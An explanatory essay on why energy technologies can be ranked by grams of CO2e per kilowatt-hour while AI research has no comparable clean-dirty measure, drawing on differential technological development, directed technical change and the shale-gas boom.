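# Why energy has a clean-dirty yardstick and AI research does not

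## What is a clean-dirty yardstick, and why would AI research need one?

A clean-dirty yardstick is a single number that ranks technologies, or lines of research, by how harmful they are. Energy's yardstick is the mass of greenhouse gas that a power source releases for each unit of electricity it delivers. Analysts state it in CO2 equivalent (CO2e), the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming as the gases released. In *Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity Generation Options* (2021), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe put coal power at 751 to 1,095 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour and onshore wind at 7.8 to 16. Even the cleanest coal plant in the study emits about 47 times as much per kilowatt-hour as the dirtiest onshore wind farm.

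AI research has no such number. The harm at issue is mostly catastrophe, such as the use of AI to build weapons or an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems, and nobody can tell from a paper how much it increased or reduced that harm. For example, *SuperHF* (2023) and *The Expertise Problem* (2022), two papers on training AI models with human feedback, each have an appendix in which the researchers ask whether their work makes AI safer or more dangerous. They answer in prose, with hedges such as "may" and "we hope", and a reader of both appendices still cannot tell which paper did more harm, or whether either did any.

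Economists call damage like the coal plant's an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. For example, a farmer may lose a harvest to a drought that other people's electricity use made more likely. People usually track an externality with a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want to know, as grams of CO2 stand in for ruined crops and flooded coasts. Scoring a technology also requires a counterfactual baseline, meaning what would have happened without it. A wind farm prevents a lot of carbon emissions if it replaces a coal plant, but none if it replaces a nuclear plant. People can judge a technology ex ante, before the results are in, as an engineer does when predicting a power station's emissions from its blueprints, or ex post, afterwards, as an inspector does when reading its fuel records.

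### Speeding up some technologies and slowing down others

Much of the demand for a yardstick in AI comes from a strategy called differential technological development. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* suggests that the first to try it may have been the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era. They urged rulers not to attack their neighbours, and they spread knowledge of how to defend a city to make aggressive war impractical.

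The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy and made the modern argument for it in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that if a technology is feasible and could make a lot of money, somebody will probably develop it despite a ban, at least if the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and the technology doesn't require rare materials or giant factories. An imperfect ban can still work for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little cheating does not ruin the result, but not for self-replicating nanobots, where one breach could end humanity. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order, so Bostrom proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, that means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors first, and delaying biological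 weapons as long as possible.

All of this requires someone to classify each technology as one to speed up, one to slow down, or neutral. Bostrom classified developments that help attackers and defenders equally as neutral. By 2019 he had also given a newer definition, which sorts technologies by whether they raise or lower existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects). In effect, this definition identifies what a yardstick would have to measure but provides no way to measure it.

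Bostrom's 2002 paper lists superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to promote. Bostrom reasoned that humanity must face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanobots and a working defence against them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, calls the passage remarkable and suspects that few people today would put work on superintelligence on the "speed up" list. Nielsen wonders whether the change came merely from what people happened to be worried about, which around 2002 was nanotechnology. A coal plant, by contrast, does not go from dirty to clean when the public starts worrying about something else. Nielsen has not settled on the opposite view of superintelligence either, and finds it at least plausible that using it for defence will prove essential.

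Nielsen then discusses five technologies whose place on the lists is open to dispute. A shield against nuclear missiles defends a country but also makes it freer to strike first, because it no longer fears retaliation. Many analysts said this of Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack can devastate a country, but its purpose is to deter the attack. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or help a government or company control them. A vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom advises against developing forms of geoengineering that would let random individuals alter the climate, though many people think of geoengineering as a remedy for climate change.

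Well-informed people often tell Nielsen that there is no ambiguity in such cases, but they disagree about which answer is obvious. Nielsen grants that the sorting is often easy for existing technology, such as flame-retardant building materials or safer aircraft. But the concept was meant for the long-run effects of new technology, where the sorting is hardest, and funders are already spending money based on it.

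Sandberg's chapter tells two stories about judging technologies before their effects are known. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, was asked whether it would make war more terrible, and he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg asks what hope anyone else has if Cold War censors could not recognise stealth technology.

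People can judge some technologies in advance. Anyone can see that solar power is roughly good and a new long-lived poison roughly bad. Sandberg thinks foresight tends to work when the danger lies in a defining feature of the technology (physicists could tell from the energies involved that a nuclear bomb would dwarf a conventional one), when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch what it does. It tends to fail for technologies with long chains of indirect effects and for general-purpose ones, and AI is about as general-purpose as technology gets. Sandberg nonetheless calls the case of AI "very clear": methods for making powerful AI safe should arrive before powerful AI does. Both judgements can be right, because the second is about which of two broad fields should advance first, not about which field a given paper advances.

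Clean energy is the usual example of success in this literature. Sandberg groups helpful technologies by how they reduce danger. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture does to a coal plant. A defensive technology leaves the risky one as it is and protects people from it. A substitute gives the same benefit with less risk. Sandberg's example is solar power, whose panels have become about 20 percent cheaper with every doubling of the total number shipped. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) also opens with low-emission technology and proposes a similar approach for AI and synthetic biology. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), uses the same model under a new name.

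That model is based on the theory of directed technical change, which is about what determines the kinds of technology that get invented. Susskind (2025), in *Directed technological change*, traces the theory to the early twentieth century, after which economists largely ignored it until they applied it to problems such as climate change and the effect of AI on work. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* explains that older climate models assumed new technology arrives on its own, so the best policy in them was a tax on emissions that rises over time. If inventors respond to prices, a government can also steer what they invent, and Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, built a growth model with "clean" and "dirty" inputs to work out how. There is evidence that inventors do respond. Aghion and colleagues, in *Carbon Taxes,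 Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, sorted car makers' patents across 80 countries into dirty (internal combustion engines) and clean (electric, hybrid and hydrogen), and found that firms facing higher fuel prices shifted towards the clean ones. The study depends on being able to tell whether an engine patent is clean or dirty.

### Safety research and capabilities research

People sort AI research into capabilities research and safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines capabilities research as training stronger models and running the experiments that find better methods, and safety research as trying to make models less harmful. Safety research covers alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intended), interpretability (studying a model's inner workings), and the testing of finished models.

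*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, describes how frontier research and safety research relate. Frontier research advances the capability frontier, which is what the best systems can do. Safety research widens the "safety range", the span of capability that developers know how to handle. Danger begins when the frontier moves beyond that range. On this account, a result that moves only one of them is easy to score, but a result that moves both is good or bad depending on which it moves further. Judging that would require measuring both on the same scale. Another difficulty is that some safety methods work only while capability stays within certain limits, so a method that counts as protection this year could offer little protection once models exceed those limits.

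Results that affect both safety and capabilities are common, and the two papers on human feedback are examples. The standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), collects people's judgements of a model's answers and trains the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes the model both better behaved and a better product. *SuperHF* introduced a simpler alternative, and reported a significant improvement on safety benchmarks with no significant change in capabilities. Those measurements suggest a clean result, but the paper also notes that the difficulty of RLHF may have kept it largely inside big AI labs. An easier method could make chatbots more usable, add to the hype and draw more investment and research into such systems. The benefit is measured in benchmark points, while the possible harm depends on how other people spend money and effort years later, and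 no common unit exists for comparing the two.

*The Expertise Problem* mixed safety and capability from the start. The researchers wanted to make RLHF more capable so that models would improve at tasks whose goals are hard to specify, including alignment research. They tested this only in small simulated control tasks, and they acknowledged that better models of what people want might also lead to other capability gains.

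Capabilities research, then, is not always dirty. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls the overall effects of greater capabilities on safety "simply mixed". Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* divides capabilities into those to limit (above all, the ability to automate AI research), those to permit (such as cancer screening), and those to encourage (such as forecasting and policy advice, which could help governments cope with everything else). A team that builds a better forecasting model is doing capabilities research by Gan's definition, yet Forethought would subsidise it.

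### Who would use a yardstick

Funders would use a clean-dirty yardstick to decide which research to pay for, and at least one funder has tried to make the calculation. *Differential Technological Development* (Beckstead, 2015), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, examined whether faster progress towards advanced AI would raise or lower the risk of human extinction. It used a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19 percent, including 5 percentage points from AI.

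That leaves 14 points for everything else. Beckstead spread them evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that advanced AI, if developed safely, would make these other risks negligible. Getting AI a year sooner would then remove about 0.164 points of other risk, but it would also leave one less year to prepare. If twenty more years of safety work would halve the risk from AI, from 5 percent to 2.5, each lost year adds 0.125 points to that risk on average. This is less than 0.164, so faster AI would be safer. If the same reduction took only fifteen years, each lost year would add 0.167 points, and slower AI would be safer.

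Nobody knows whether the right figure is fifteen, twenty or something else. Beckstead could find no simple and reasonable way to model how much a speed-up would add to the risk from AI, had little confidence in the survey's numbers, and concluded that the net effect was unclear. The assumed size of the risk matters just as much. If AI is a tenth as dangerous as everything else combined, its risk would have to grow by nearly 12 percent for each year of speed-up to cancel the benefit, but by only 0.4 percent if AI is three times as dangerous as everything else. Even this careful ex ante judgement, with its explicit baseline, does not establish whether the net effect of the field as a whole is positive or negative, let alone that of one grant application.

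Researchers would use a yardstick to choose their next project. A doctoral student might have one idea for making human feedback cheaper and another for reading a model's internal workings. Without one, the student can fill in an appendix like the two above or go by reputation. Reputation is a poor guide because people often label work as relevant to safety by default when a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it, as *Safetywashing* (2024) describes.

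Regulators would need a clean-dirty yardstick to decide what counts towards a legal requirement. Gan analyses several proposals for slowing AI down. One, from the AI Futures Project, sets minimum shares for how a lab uses its compute, the calculations its chips perform. In the example, 70 percent goes to serving customers and 25 percent to published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capabilities research. To enforce this, a regulator must decide whether an experiment with human feedback counts as safety research or capabilities research. Even with a correct ruling, the regulator would not know how much protection the 25 percent provides, because, as Gan notes, nobody has measured what safety research achieves in units of hazard.

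Perhaps regulators can manage without precision. Forethought proposes that only an international project should train AI that both exceeds a compute threshold and is aimed at automating AI research or at other potentially catastrophic technologies. A reader objected that it would be hard to define such automation precisely. Forethought argues that fraud is illegal even though no statute can list every form of it, and that inspectors could watch training runs of that size closely because only a handful of companies could afford them. I think that is a fair defence of banning a few extreme projects.

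A compute floor requires a more precise yardstick, because every routine experiment in the lab has to be classified as safety research or not. A lab that is short of its 25 percent has a strong incentive to call its human-feedback work safety research.

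## How does a tonne of CO2 let analysts score an energy technology?

An energy regulator has an easier job, because sorting power plants takes one number for each. The growth model that Acemoglu and colleagues published in 2012 shows how simple the sorting can be. Its economy makes everything from two inputs, a clean one and a dirty one, which stand for something like renewable energy and fossil fuel. The quality of the environment, S, changes from one period to the next by this rule:

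S(next) = (1 + δ) × S(now) − ξ × D(now)

Here D is the amount of dirty input produced, δ is the rate at which the environment recovers, and ξ (xi) is the damage from each unit of dirty input. S cannot rise above its unpolluted level. If S falls to zero, it stays there, which counts as an environmental disaster in the model.

Suppose S is 90 on a scale of 100, nature repairs 1 percent per period, ξ is 0.5, and the economy makes 10 units of the dirty input. Nature adds 0.9, pollution removes 5, and S falls to 85.9. If the economy doubled its clean output, S would still fall to 85.9, because clean output does not appear in the equation. In this model, "dirty" means only that an input's coefficient in the equation is above zero.

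### What a government can do with one coefficient

The rest of the model is about which input inventors choose to improve. Each scientist picks a sector and tries to build a better machine for it, hoping for a profitable patent. The more advanced sector offers better machines to build on and more customers, while the backward sector's product sells at a higher price. When the two inputs can easily replace each other, the advanced sector is more attractive. Fossil fuel starts out ahead, so without a policy all research goes into it, dirty output grows without limit, and the economy ends in disaster.

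A subsidy for clean research can prevent this, and it may only need to be temporary, because once clean machines are far enough ahead, scientists keep improving them for profit. A temporary subsidy is enough if the environment starts in good enough condition and the elasticity of substitution (how readily buyers switch between the inputs when relative prices change) is at least 1/(1 − α), where α is the share of machines in production. If that share is a third, the threshold is 1.5. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* cites estimates of 2 to 3 for clean and dirty energy, and above 3 for electricity generation, so relying on a temporary subsidy looks realistic. Below the threshold, dirty output keeps growing even after all the scientists have moved to clean research, and the government has to intervene permanently. If the economy needs both inputs together, it can avoid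 disaster only if it stops growing.

The best policy in the model combines a carbon tax, which reduces emissions now, with a research subsidy. The subsidy is needed because inventors earn nothing from later inventions that build on theirs. This affects clean technology more than dirty technology, because most of the market for clean technology is in the future. A carbon tax could be enough if the model instead assumed permanent patents and new products that do not build on old ones. In either case, delay raises the economic cost, because each year of dirty research puts clean machines further behind.

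Officials only have to know which input has a ξ above zero and roughly how large it is, so they don't need to guess which solar cell or battery will succeed. Acemoglu (2023) generalises this in *Distorted Innovation*, arguing that a government can correct the direction of research without picking winners if the externality can be measured. He leaves aside other ways research can go wrong, such as a fad for one topic, partly because it is harder to determine objectively whether an untried approach would have done better.

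### From fuel to grams per kilowatt-hour

The model holds ξ constant, so it leaves out inventions that get more electricity from the same fuel. Real plants differ, and engineers calculate each plant's CO2 emissions by multiplying the fuel it burns by an emission factor, the amount of CO2 that each unit of that fuel releases.

*Technology-specific Cost and Performance Parameters* (Schlömer, Bruckner and colleagues, 2014), an annex to a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), lists an efficiency of 39 percent for the median coal plant. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so this plant burns about 9.2 megajoules of coal for each kilowatt-hour it generates. Hard coal releases about 95 grams of CO2 per megajoule, so the plant emits roughly 875 grams per kilowatt-hour. The least efficient coal plants in the annex, at 33 percent, would emit about 1,040 grams, and the most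 efficient, at 48 percent, about 710. Natural gas releases about 56 grams per megajoule, and the median modern gas plant is 55 percent efficient, so it emits about 367 grams per kilowatt-hour.

A wind turbine scores zero by this method because it burns nothing, even though making its steel and concrete emits CO2. Life-cycle assessment adds up the emissions from mining, manufacturing, construction, operation and disposal, and divides the total by the electricity the plant delivers in its lifetime. The United Nations study of electricity, UNECE (2022), did this for twelve world regions. The ranges in the table reflect differences between regions and between plant designs.

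| Technology | Grams of CO2e per kWh (UNECE) |
|---|---|
| Coal | 751–1,095 |
| Coal with carbon capture | 147–469 |
| Natural gas | 403–513 |
| Natural gas with carbon capture | 92–220 |
| Hydropower | 6–147 |
| Concentrated solar power | 27–122 |
| Solar panels | 8.0–83 |
| Offshore wind | 12–23 |
| Onshore wind | 7.8–16 |
| Nuclear | 5.1–6.4 |

The lowest figure for ordinary coal is well above the highest for gas, and the lowest figure for ordinary gas is well above the highest for any renewable source. Those rankings hold in every region that UNECE covered. The method separates low-carbon sources much less clearly. Solar panels can score better or worse than wind, depending on where the factory gets its power, how sunny the site is and how long the panels last. Up to 99 percent of a panel's emissions come from making and installing equipment, so doubling the electricity a panel delivers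 over its life roughly halves its score.

The figures also have gaps. UNECE did not calculate precise uncertainties, left out batteries and grid upgrades, and mostly excluded emissions from reservoir sediment, which can be very high in the tropics. Accounting for these could change how hydropower and solar power rank against each other, but the correction would have to be enormous to put onshore wind near coal.

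The "e" in CO2e covers the other greenhouse gases, which analysts convert to equivalent amounts of CO2 using global warming potentials. A gas's global warming potential is the extra heat that a kilogram of it traps over a set period, usually 100 years, divided by the extra heat that a kilogram of CO2 traps over the same period. The choice of period matters a lot for methane, which breaks down within about a decade. The IPCC's 2014 report gave methane a 100-year value of 28.

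For example, the median gas plant burns about 130 grams of gas per kilowatt-hour. If another 1 percent leaks on the way to the plant, 1.3 grams of methane escape per kilowatt-hour. Each gram of methane counts as 28 grams of CO2, so the leak adds about 37 grams and raises the plant's score from 367 grams to 404.

### What the wind farm replaced

Grams per kilowatt-hour describe a plant on its own. To work out how much good a wind farm did, an analyst also needs the counterfactual baseline, and the score is a subtraction:

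emissions avoided = baseline emissions − the wind farm's own emissions

A 330-megawatt wind farm at a good site would produce about one terawatt-hour, or a billion kilowatt-hours, in a year. At 10 grams per kilowatt-hour, the life-cycle emissions for that electricity are 10,000 tonnes. To produce the same amount, a coal plant at 900 grams would emit 900,000 tonnes and a gas plant at 450 grams would emit 450,000. The wind farm therefore avoids 890,000 tonnes if it replaces coal, or 440,000 if it replaces gas.

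The choice between these baselines changes the result by a factor of two. Analysts can't measure the right baseline directly, because it depends on which plants the grid operator would have run or which plant an investor would have built. But the result has the same sign under both baselines, so an analyst who knows only that the wind farm replaced some kind of fossil fuel knows that it reduced emissions by several hundred thousand tonnes.

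The wind farm could have added emissions if it replaced another very clean source. Replacing a nuclear plant at 6 grams, for example, would have added 4,000 tonnes. That is less than half a percent of what the wind farm saves against coal, so even mistaking the baseline in this way would do little harm.

### The six conditions

The calculation works because of six properties of a tonne of CO2.

1. Analysts can measure it. Burning 12 grams of carbon makes 44 grams of CO2, because the carbon atoms have to go somewhere. A plant's operator can therefore work out its emissions from the weight of the coal and a chemical analysis of it. Many large plants also have sensors in their chimneys, which provide a check.

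2. It does the same harm whoever emits it. Winds spread CO2 around a hemisphere within weeks or months and through the whole lower atmosphere within a year or two, and much of it then stays in the air for centuries. A tonne from Poland therefore warms the planet as much as a tonne from Texas. Sulphur dioxide is different. Most of it leaves the lower atmosphere within days, so the harm depends on who lives downwind.

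3. It adds up. Warming is roughly proportional to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans and land also absorb a smaller share of later emissions, and these effects roughly cancel out. Avoiding 890,000 tonnes thus prevents about 0.4 millionths of a degree of warming, and a thousand such wind farms prevent a thousand times as much.

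4. It has a fixed sign. CO2 absorbs heat that the Earth would otherwise lose to space, and there is no concentration at which an extra tonne starts to cool the planet. The purpose of the emission makes no difference either. A hospital's tonne warms the planet as much as a casino's.

5. It converts between kinds of harm. A gas plant causes warming through CO2 from its chimney and through methane from leaking pipes. Without a conversion factor it would have two scores, and an analyst could not compare it with a plant that emits more CO2 but leaks less. The conversion covers only harm that comes from warming, so it cannot combine CO2 with, say, toxic mining waste.

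6. Analysts can trace it to a technology. The carbon came out of the plant's own fuel, or out of the steelworks and factories that supplied its parts. Nobody can trace a particular flood back to a particular plant, but the score does not require that. It is enough to trace the tonnes, because each does the same harm.

The second condition, that a tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted, simplifies the accounting most. If the effect depended on the plant's location, as it does for sulphur dioxide, a global table of grams per kilowatt-hour would not measure harm. Analysts would need a separate estimate for each site that accounted for local winds, population and hospitals.

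### Ranking without a price

Economists disagree widely about the social cost of carbon, which is the damage a tonne of CO2 does, measured in money. The first Trump administration put it at between $1 and $7, the Biden administration used $51 as an interim figure, and the US Environmental Protection Agency settled on $190 in 2023. The economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated more than $1,000 in a 2024 working paper.

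The gap is partly ethical, because the lowest figures counted only damage inside the United States and gave little weight to future generations. Evidence also played a part. Bilal and Känzig used changes in global temperature to estimate damage, while most earlier work had used local temperature.

At $1 a tonne, the wind farm that replaced coal prevented $890,000 of damage. It prevented $169 million at $190 a tonne and $890 million at $1,000. At each price, coal does 90 times as much climate damage per kilowatt-hour as wind. The price multiplies both technologies' emissions equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

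The ranking depends on the price of a tonne of CO2 being above zero. A few model runs have put it slightly below, mostly in FUND, an economic model that includes benefits such as faster plant growth and lower heating bills. These runs discount the future heavily, so early gains outweigh later losses. If they were right, coal would rank as cleaner than technologies that emit less CO2. Very few economists believe the price is negative, and the rest can agree on the ranking even if their estimates of the damage differ a thousandfold.

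Tonnes of CO2 are enough to show which technology is cleaner, but deciding how much to pay for cleaner power also requires a price per tonne. In the 2014 figures from Schlömer and colleagues, the median coal plant produced electricity for $78 per megawatt-hour when it ran for most of the year, and the median onshore wind farm at a good site for $84. A charge of $100 per tonne raised coal to $150 and left wind at $84. The two cost the same at about $8 per tonne, so valuing a tonne at $51 instead of $1 would have switched a government's choice from coal to wind. Wind has become much cheaper since then, but the same reasoning applies.

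### How the unit was made

A tonne of CO2 is a physical quantity, but counting other greenhouse gases on the same scale required an invented unit, the tonne of CO2 equivalent. In 1990, the IPCC's first report offered global warming potentials as an index, modelled on an existing one for ozone-depleting chemicals. Its 100-year values were 21 for methane and 290 for nitrous oxide. The scientists presented the index as a simple approach that would illustrate the difficulties of the idea, and warned that there was no universally accepted method.

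Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries accepted limits on their combined emissions of six kinds of greenhouse gas, added together using the 100-year global warming potentials from the IPCC's second report. A country could then meet its target by reducing whichever gas was cheapest to cut.

*Making things the same* (MacKenzie, 2009), a study of carbon markets, examines how people came to measure different gases on one scale. A lot of money could depend on the conversion factor. HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, had an official value of 11,700, so a factory that destroyed one tonne of it could earn credits for 11,700 tonnes of CO2. Later IPCC reports put the figure anywhere from 12,000 to 14,800, so the credits for destroying the same tonne depended on which report the rules cited.

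MacKenzie also describes how accountants struggled to find a standard treatment for the right to emit, so companies could agree on how many tonnes they had emitted and still not know how to enter a permit in their books. Liu (2020), in *Pacifying uncooperative carbon*, points out that carbon emissions have no colour or smell, and that turning them into something people can trade takes tedious and often disputed work. Dalsgaard (2013), in *The commensurability of carbon*, considers a more ambitious use of carbon, as a "universal yardstick for value" across the environment, the economy and development. That use is controversial because some people regard these as separate moral spheres.

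These studies show that the unit depends partly on human choices, but those choices have little effect on the comparison of coal with wind. Most of the life-cycle emissions of an ordinary coal or gas plant come from burning the fuel, and CO2 from a chimney needs no conversion. For the gas plant with the 1 percent leak, replacing methane's 1990 value of 21 with the later 28 adds 9 grams to a score of about 400. An error in the conversion factor matters much more when most of the warming comes from a gas other than CO2, such as HFC-23.

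### What researchers have learned with it

The tonne of CO2 has helped economists study what makes technology cleaner. Aghion et al. used fuel prices to stand in for a carbon tax in their study of car patents. This is reasonable because the carbon in a litre of petrol hardly varies. Each litre releases about 2.3 kilograms of CO2, so a tax of $50 per tonne would add about 12 cents to its price.

Besides the effect of fuel prices, they found that innovation is path dependent, as the 2012 model predicts. A car maker's past clean or dirty patents influenced what it invented next, and so did the inventions of others around it. They also simulated how far carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty technology.

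Aghion et al. did not score any patent in tonnes, however. They needed only two categories, and they could sort inventions by engine type because the emissions of each type are well understood. The categories are coarse, since hybrids count as clean although they burn petrol, and a patent that makes petrol engines more efficient may save more CO2 than a battery patent that nobody uses. But the labels are defensible because they are based on the average emissions of each engine type.

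Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) used the unit more directly in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* to find out which policies had worked. They had a database of about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. Testing each one separately was impractical, so they first searched the CO2 record for sudden large drops, then looked for policies that might explain them.

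They did this separately for buildings, electricity, industry and transport. For each country they estimated what emissions would have been without the drop, using other countries as a control group and allowing for population, economic growth and the weather. This estimate is a counterfactual baseline, like the coal plant in the wind farm example, but the researchers derived it from data.

The search found 69 large drops, and in 63 cases the country had adopted or tightened at least one policy within two years of the drop. The average drop was 19.4 percent, and the total reduction was between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2. Most of the policies worked better in combination. For example, bans and phase-outs of fossil heating were associated with a drop of about 32 percent in buildings when combined with other policies, but only about 13 percent when used alone. The exception was taxation,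 which worked about as well or better alone in every sector.

Some of the other 1,400 or so policies may also have cut emissions, because the method could detect only drops of at least 4.5 to 13 percent. It also links policies to drops by their timing, and 70 percent of the matched drops had more than one candidate policy. In Britain's power sector, for example, emissions dropped sharply in 2015 and again in 2016, after the government set a minimum carbon price in 2013. Earlier studies gave most of the credit to that price, but Britain had also subsidised renewables, tightened its air pollution standards and announced the end of coal power. Stechemesser and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out that a single policy in such a mix caused most of the drop.

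Although the causes are uncertain, the researchers knew what they were counting. They treated a tonne from a Chinese steelworks the same as a tonne from a British power station. They could also compare the results with the cuts governments still have to make. To meet the Paris Agreement's climate targets, the world would have to emit about 23 billion tonnes of CO2e less in 2030 than current pledges imply. If all 41 countries achieved one average-sized drop in every sector before then, they would close 26 percent of that gap.

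## When does counting CO2 fail to settle whether a technology is clean?

A country that replaces its coal plants with gas plants looks like a success in any search for sudden drops in emissions, because gas releases less than half as much CO2 per kilowatt-hour as coal. It is harder to say whether gas is a clean technology. Better data could settle disagreements about how many tonnes of emissions it adds or removes, but no measurement can settle what to count, such as which years and whose losses matter. Debates about gas, efficient cars and nuclear power involve both kinds of disagreement, in different proportions.

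### Shale gas and the inventions it displaced

Between 2007 and 2018, horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing raised US shale gas production more than twelvefold. Power companies burned the cheap gas in place of coal, and emissions from US electricity fell. Over roughly the same period, inventors turned away from clean power, and renewable energy's share of US patent applications fell from 1.9 percent in 2009 to 0.8 percent in 2016. In *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024) asked whether the loss of clean energy inventions could eventually outweigh the emissions saved by burning less coal.

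They first looked for a link between gas prices and patents in 32 countries from 1978 to 2016. When gas was 1 percent more expensive, the ratio of green to fossil-fuel electricity patents by domestic inventors was about 0.25 percent higher two years later. This is a correlation, and they acknowledge that inventors may also have run out of easy ideas in clean energy. Cheap Chinese solar panels could be another cause, but US patents for wind power fell in the same way.

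Their model extends the 2012 model of clean and dirty inputs to three sources of electricity: coal, gas and clean power. A breakthrough in gas drilling then affects emissions in three ways. Gas replaces some coal and renewable power, but mostly coal because renewables start out small, so the average kilowatt-hour gets cleaner. Electricity also gets cheaper, so people use more of it. More slowly, cheap gas shifts research toward fossil-fuel plants by making them more profitable to improve. As in the 2012 model, a technology that falls behind then attracts even fewer scientists.

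The long-run outcome depends on how advanced clean technology was before the boom. If it was advanced enough, the economy still switches to clean power, but later. If it was very backward, the economy would have stayed on fossil fuels even without the boom. If it was somewhere in between, the economy never switches, though it would have without the boom. The researchers call this a fossil-fuel trap.

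Acemoglu and colleagues tested which case applied to the United States by fitting the model to its electricity sector in 2006–2010, using cost data from individual power plants. Coal power emitted 1,001 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour and gas power 429. They represented the boom as a doubling of productivity in gas extraction, because gas went from 2.8 times the cost of coal to 1.4 times within five years.

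In the model, the boom cut emissions from electricity by about 4.5 percent at first but began raising them as early as 2023. By 2100, annual emissions are 30 to 35 percent higher than they would have been without the boom. If US policy had stayed as it was between 2006 and 2020, the country would have fallen into the trap. It would escape, after a long delay, if the clean-energy subsidies in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act lasted forever. Congress voted in 2025 to phase out the act's tax credits for wind and solar power early, so this more hopeful scenario no longer describes US policy.

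A century-long forecast from a model this simple deserves caution, but the model did closely match one set of data that the researchers had not used to fit it. Its ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents was 1.52 before the boom and 1.08 after it, compared with actual ratios of 1.47 and 1.02.

The permanent trap is the most doubtful part because it depends on clean inventors learning nothing from fossil-fuel technology. Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, points out that they often learn from it. Tesla's engineers, for example, made their first prototype by taking the engine out of a petrol car and filling the space with batteries. Donald used citations between US patents to estimate how much knowledge crosses between technologies, and found enough to prevent a permanent lock-in of fossil fuels in both electricity and transport. Without this borrowing, the model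 wrongly predicts that dirty technologies became more entrenched in the 2010s. Even with it, electricity technology would take 97 years to get halfway to its new long-run state after the introduction of a $51 carbon price and a 30 percent subsidy for clean research.

This is mainly a dispute over the number of tonnes. Both models treat a tonne the same way but differ on how inventors respond to a market that favours fossil fuels. An analyst who knew each year's emissions with and without the boom could add them up and compare the totals, but nobody knows them. Although a tonne of CO2 always counts as dirty, a technology that changes other people's emissions can raise or lower the total, and stopping the count early can reverse the answer. In the model, shale gas looks clean if the count stops in 2022 and dirty if it continues to 2100.

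The researchers' verdict on the boom also depends on what they chose to count. They estimate that, under the earlier policies, it did as much harm as a 1.5 percent cut in consumption every year. For this estimate, they discount the welfare of future people by 1 percent a year. At a rate above 2 percent, the boom becomes beneficial, because its benefits come earlier than its harms. It also becomes beneficial, by 0.1 percent, if they leave out climate damage outside the United States. With a high enough carbon tax and large enough subsidies for clean research, the same drilling technology would have made the country better off even with foreign damage included.

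### A gas plant that leaks

The shale gas calculation counted only CO2 and left out leaked methane. Suppose a gas plant is 50 percent efficient and 3 percent of the gas leaks between the well and the plant, though real leakage varies a lot between gas fields.

For each kilowatt-hour, the plant burns 7.2 megajoules of gas, or about 144 grams, and its chimney emits about 404 grams of CO2. Three grams of gas leak for every 97 that reach the plant, so about 4.45 grams of methane escape per kilowatt-hour. The IPCC's latest factor for converting leaked fossil methane to its CO2 equivalent is 29.8 over 100 years and about 83 over 20 years.

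| Grams of CO2e per kWh | 100-year factor | 20-year factor |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 from the chimney | 404 | 404 |
| Leaked methane | 133 | 369 |
| Total for the gas plant | 537 | 773 |
| Median coal plant, CO2 only | 875 | 875 |
| Most efficient coal plant, CO2 only | 710 | 710 |

The leaky gas plant is clearly cleaner than any of the coal plants with the 100-year factor. With the 20-year factor, it is only 12 percent cleaner than the median coal plant and dirtier than the most efficient one. Gas becomes as bad as median coal at a leak rate of about 10 percent with the 100-year factor and about 4 percent with the 20-year factor.

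This comparison unfairly favors coal because it leaves out the methane that leaks from coal mines. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a US Department of Energy analysis that included the whole supply chain of both fuels, which raised coal's score from 1,001 grams to 1,124 and gas's from 429 to 489. Gas still scored a little under half as much as coal. That analysis reflects average American conditions, and gas from a particularly leaky field could score much worse.

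Part of the problem is measurement. Inspectors can look for leaks, and scientists can improve the conversion factor, which is still uncertain. Gillenwater and Benchimol (2024), in *Which methane GWP value do I use?*, put the uncertainty at about 40 percent in either direction. For the plant in the example, the leak could therefore add between about 84 and 182 grams on the 100-year scale. Gas is still cleaner than coal at the higher figure.

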